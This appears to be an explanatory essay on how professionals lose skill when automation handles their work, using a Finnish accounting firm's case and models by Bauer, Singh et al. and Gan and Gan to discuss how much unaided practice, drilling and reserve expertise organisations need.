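The software was so accurate that the tax office's questions almost stopped. The accountants gradually gave up three habits that had kept them competent. They no longer followed the steps between the figures they entered and the finished report. They stopped keeping up with the yearly changes in tax law because the supplier built them into the software. And they sent off reports without properly checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

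As a precaution, AccComp had appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. But the firm only encouraged the others to attend the courses and never tested what they knew. One accountant recalled not paying attention during the internal sessions because the software already handled whatever had changed.

The software could also show the reasoning behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may have encouraged reliance, because people knew they could find an explanation if they needed one. This is a problem for rules that depend on users being able to review the basis for a recommendation, such as the US exemption for some clinical software.

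In 2015 managers moved all of the firm's accounting to a single system to simplify its IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use Excel. The key user disliked the decision and soon left.

The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old software did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) quotes an accountant who recalled that the firm had left out what someone called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of figures. Nobody had allocated the differences for two years when clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match.

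The accountants knew that the software was gone, but they didn't know that no one had been doing one of its tasks since. Announcing an outage is not enough if people don't know what the tool was doing for them.

### Relearning the work

The accountants had largely forgotten how to account for fixed assets by hand. Several times they did not know how to calculate or report depreciation, and they did not realise that some steps were needed. When the head of their unit asked one of them where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the old software's report.

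AccComp first hired consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. The accountants then studied the law and the old software's manual. They could still open past client records in the old software, so they copied its reports into Excel and tried to work out how it had reached its figures. The firm ran workshops on example cases, had the accountants write their own manuals, and sent them to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

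Relearning was also hard on the staff. One accountant who had mostly done basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. Her manager called the firm's decision frustrating but thought the team would now be more likely to notice a wrong number. AccComp later tried to automate the repetitive parts again, while expecting the accountants to understand the whole process.

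### What a single firm can show

The case shows that qualified professionals can lose skill at a task even when the software works correctly and the firm has tried to keep their knowledge up to date. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much skill people typically lose. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived, so there is no baseline to compare with. The evidence consists of recollections from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. The firm used the software for seven years according to one paper and over a decade according to the other.

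"Deskilling" also describes only part of what went wrong. One of the accountants had never done this work without the software, so she had no skill to lose. The key user, who knew the most, had left. And the new system lacked even the customised module the firm had used before 2008, so accountants who had kept all their old skills would still have had worse tools than before. Each of these lowered the current baseline, $B_t$, but training can't make up for the missing module.

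The researchers were studying automation in general when they came across AccComp's difficulties and changed their focus. They would probably not have written a paper about a firm whose accountants had coped well. In 2018 they suggested comparing firms that had kept the software with similar firms that had dropped it, which would better show how typical AccComp was.

### How much unaided work is enough

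We can't tell from AccComp's experience how much practice would have prevented the problem. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) offers a formula for this, though the paper is mainly about whether professionals can accept more liability for mistakes to prove to clients that they could still do the work without AI. Its account of learning and forgetting comes from *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026).

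The formula uses four quantities:

- $h$ is the share of cases that a person works through, instead of just approving the AI's output;
- $\pi$ is the probability that the AI fails on a case;
- $\varphi$ is the learning rate, or how much skill people gain from handling failures;
- $\gamma$ is the erosion rate, or how much skill they lose through the cases they only approve.

In each period, skill rises or falls in proportion to

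$$\varphi \pi h - \gamma(1-h).$$

The learning term contains $\pi$ because, in this model, people learn only from cases where the AI fails. Skill holds steady when learning equals erosion, so that $\varphi \pi h = \gamma(1-h)$. Solving for $h$ gives the smallest share that prevents a decline:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}.$$

For radiology, Bauer sets $\gamma = 0.45$, $\varphi = 0.40$ and $\pi = 0.10$, so

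$$h_{\min} = \frac{0.45}{0.04 + 0.45} \approx 0.92.$$

Radiologists would have to work through 92% of cases themselves, losing most of the time the AI saves. If the AI failed half as often, the share would rise to about 96%. With a more reliable AI, people have fewer failures to learn from but still lose skill on every case they merely approve.

The result changes a great deal if people also learn from checking the AI's correct output. Let $\kappa$ be how much such a check teaches, as a fraction of what handling a failure teaches. Then

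$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\,[\pi + \kappa(1-\pi)] + \gamma}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the bracketed term is $0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55$, and the required share falls to $0.45/0.67$, or about 0.67. With $\kappa = 1$, the share is about 0.53, and the AI's failure rate no longer matters.

Bauer argues that $\kappa$ is probably close to zero, citing the experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues misled radiologists with wrong suggestions about mammograms. But that experiment measured how well radiologists read mammograms with a suggestion in front of them, not what they learned. A radiologist who reads a scan with the AI switched off does the same work whether or not the AI would have got it right. For that kind of practice, a $\kappa$ near 1 seems more plausible, provided the radiologist later finds out the correct answer. The 92% figure may therefore be a better measure of how little people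 learn from supervising a good AI than of how much unaided practice they need.

The other values are rough too, and Bauer says they indicate orders of magnitude and are not estimates. The erosion rate for radiology rests partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, which concerns a different specialty and may not show deskilling at all. With the learning rate fixed, raising or lowering the erosion rate by half moves the share only between 0.85 and 0.94. If people learned ten times as much from each failure, the share would drop to 0.53.

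The model also implies that people who stay below the minimum lose skill faster and faster until they have none. Casner's airline pilots did not lose their hand-flying skill that way. The formula helps identify what a department should measure, but its output is no basis for a staffing plan.

### Why a firm may keep too little

A firm might not give its workers enough practice even if it knew exactly how much they needed. Singh and colleagues model a firm whose AI, when it works, outperforms the worker. Involving the worker more lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. The worker can take that skill to another employer, so the firm bears the whole loss in output but may receive only part of the benefit.

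In an invented example, unaided practice costs a firm €8,000 a year per worker, and the resulting skill saves an average of €10,000 a year when the AI fails, so the practice is worth paying for. But if there is a 30% chance that the worker leaves before the firm benefits, the firm can expect to save only €7,000, which is less than the practice costs, and it has a reason to stop. The skill is still worth more than it costs, but some of that value would go to the worker or the next employer.

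Suppose instead that nobody leaves but the AI starts failing half as often. The expected saving falls to €5,000, and the firm again stops paying for practice. This time it is not underinvesting, because the skill has become less valuable. An outside observer would see the same decision in both cases. A more capable AI can also make practice more expensive, since the firm gives up more output whenever a person does the work.

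Job mobility doesn't always reduce practice. Employers that offer similar pay may compete for workers by offering jobs that teach more. Singh and colleagues find that this can lead firms to involve workers more, if workers care enough about what they will learn. But competition for staff could also mean less practice for the people least able to cope with an outage. A firm whose workers can't leave involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn, while a firm competing for staff may favour those already nearly as good as the AI.

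The model covers two periods and has not been fitted to data from real firms. But the basic risk it describes matches what happened at AccComp, which concentrated its training on one employee and lost much of the benefit when that employee left.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan show that a firm can end up with a weak fallback even if nobody leaves and the firm pays for every mistake. In their model, reviewers work alongside an automated checker to find errors, and they build their skill by diagnosing problems themselves. As the checker improves, it catches more of the errors they would have caught, so an extra hour of practice prevents fewer errors while the checker is working. The firm then saves money by cutting the practice that made its reviewers skilled.

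Their simulation compares three checkers after each has worked for a long time without interruption:

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | At the start of an outage | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from the model with assumed values, not from measurements. The firm with the best checker starts the outage in the worst position but recovers because it begins rebuilding skill at once. Averaged over normal periods and outages, it still misses fewer errors (8.8%) than the firm with the weakest checker (15.0%). As with autopilots, the better tool can be worth having despite the weaker fallback. A firm might also keep too little skill for a worse reason, which is that others bear part of the harm from its errors. With the intermediate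 checker, a firm that bears only 30% of that harm catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%.

Gan and Gan recommend choosing a minimum detection rate for outages, then calculating how much skill the firm needs in reserve to meet it. Retraining after the outage begins may be too late. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they have to start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.37, times the skill required. In the simulation, catching at least half of errors during any outage adds nothing to the cost of the cheapest plan with the two weaker checkers, and about 15% with the best one.

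They also suggest accepting more false alarms during an outage. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with the best checker's weakened reserve, and requires no training. A false alarm does little harm if it means a second look at an invoice, but more if it means an unnecessary biopsy.

### Practice, drills, specialists and manuals

Regular unaided work keeps the most people in practice, but it usually costs the most. Singh and colleagues list ways employers and schools arrange it, such as providing AI-free settings, requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to the AI, or asking people to commit to an answer before they consult it.

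AccComp could have had its accountants do one client in 20 by hand while the software was running, and compare their results with the software's. The software was accurate enough to serve as an answer key, so a missing allocation would have shown up as a mismatch years before it mattered. An organisation whose tool makes frequent mistakes would need another source of correct answers.

How much practice to require is mostly guesswork. Gan and Gan describe the US rule for licensed nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. That is about a ninth of a full-time job, far below Bauer's nine-tenths for radiologists. The comparison is rough, because the operators work with automated equipment and must also pass annual tests. Still, it suggests that modest practice with regular testing is a more realistic starting point. Gan and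 Gan propose testing reviewers with planted errors and having anyone who falls short work under supervision for a while.

A withdrawal drill, in which the organisation switches the tool off and carries on working, can reveal problems beyond individual skill, such as too few staff, missing old equipment, or a task nobody remembered the tool was doing. But a drill once a year won't keep anyone in practice, and a short one can miss rare tasks. A one-day drill at AccComp might have gone smoothly if no tax report was due that day. In a useful drill, staff would have taken a few clients through a full reporting cycle.

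Training a small specialist group costs less than keeping everyone in practice. AccComp had only one specialist, which was clearly too few. Even a larger group may be unable to do all the work in an outage. Suppose fixed assets take two full-time accountants with the software and six without it. Two specialists could preserve the skill and teach others, but they could do only a third of the work, so they are most useful when the rest can wait.

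Written procedures are cheap and remain when people leave, and the old software's manual helped AccComp recover. But they preserve rules better than judgment, and they go out of date when the law changes. The most valuable document for AccComp would have been a list of everything the software did, written before the firm removed it. Frimpong proposes an auditable checklist for withdrawing AI systems, and such a list would be a sensible starting point.

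Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave the question of how well such measures work to future research. Until then, a cautious organisation could write the list, run a drill, and use the results to decide how many people need regular practice. Training everyone from the start risks spending most of the money on skills they still have.

### When to let the skill go

Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, and that losing skills becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. AccComp's accountants were in that position, since they were legally responsible for the reports. But their manager said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the right approach.

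It isn't clear that AccComp was wrong to let the skill fade. It had seven years of faster work, and it could hire the supplier's consultants when it needed help. The papers don't report what the firm saved or what the recovery cost, so we can't tell whether seven years of regular practice would have been cheaper. The clearer mistake was withdrawing the software without first checking what the staff could still do.

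Gan and Gan accept that the necessary human reserve can be small or even zero if another check remains available, the work can safely wait, or outside experts can arrive in time. A second automated system is often the obvious candidate for that other check. If two systems are each unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Keeping a whole department in practice for those 53 minutes would be hard to justify unless an error in that time could be disastrous.

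Keeping the two systems independent is difficult. If one outage in ten affects both, perhaps because they run on the same cloud service, the time without either rises to almost nine hours a year. Wrong output is even harder to guard against with a second system, because both can give the same wrong answer if they rely on the same mistaken reference material. When their answers differ, someone has to decide which is right or hold the case until an expert can review it. So a second system can replace most of the people who would do the work in an outage, but an organisation will often still need a few who can judge difficult cases.

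Giving up the human fallback also makes a firm dependent on whoever still has the knowledge. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that this gives the supplier more bargaining power. AccComp could recover because the supplier's consultants and the Chamber of Commerce's trainers still understood the work. One firm can rely on such people at little risk, but if most firms do the same, fewer accountants will learn the work well enough to become consultants and trainers.
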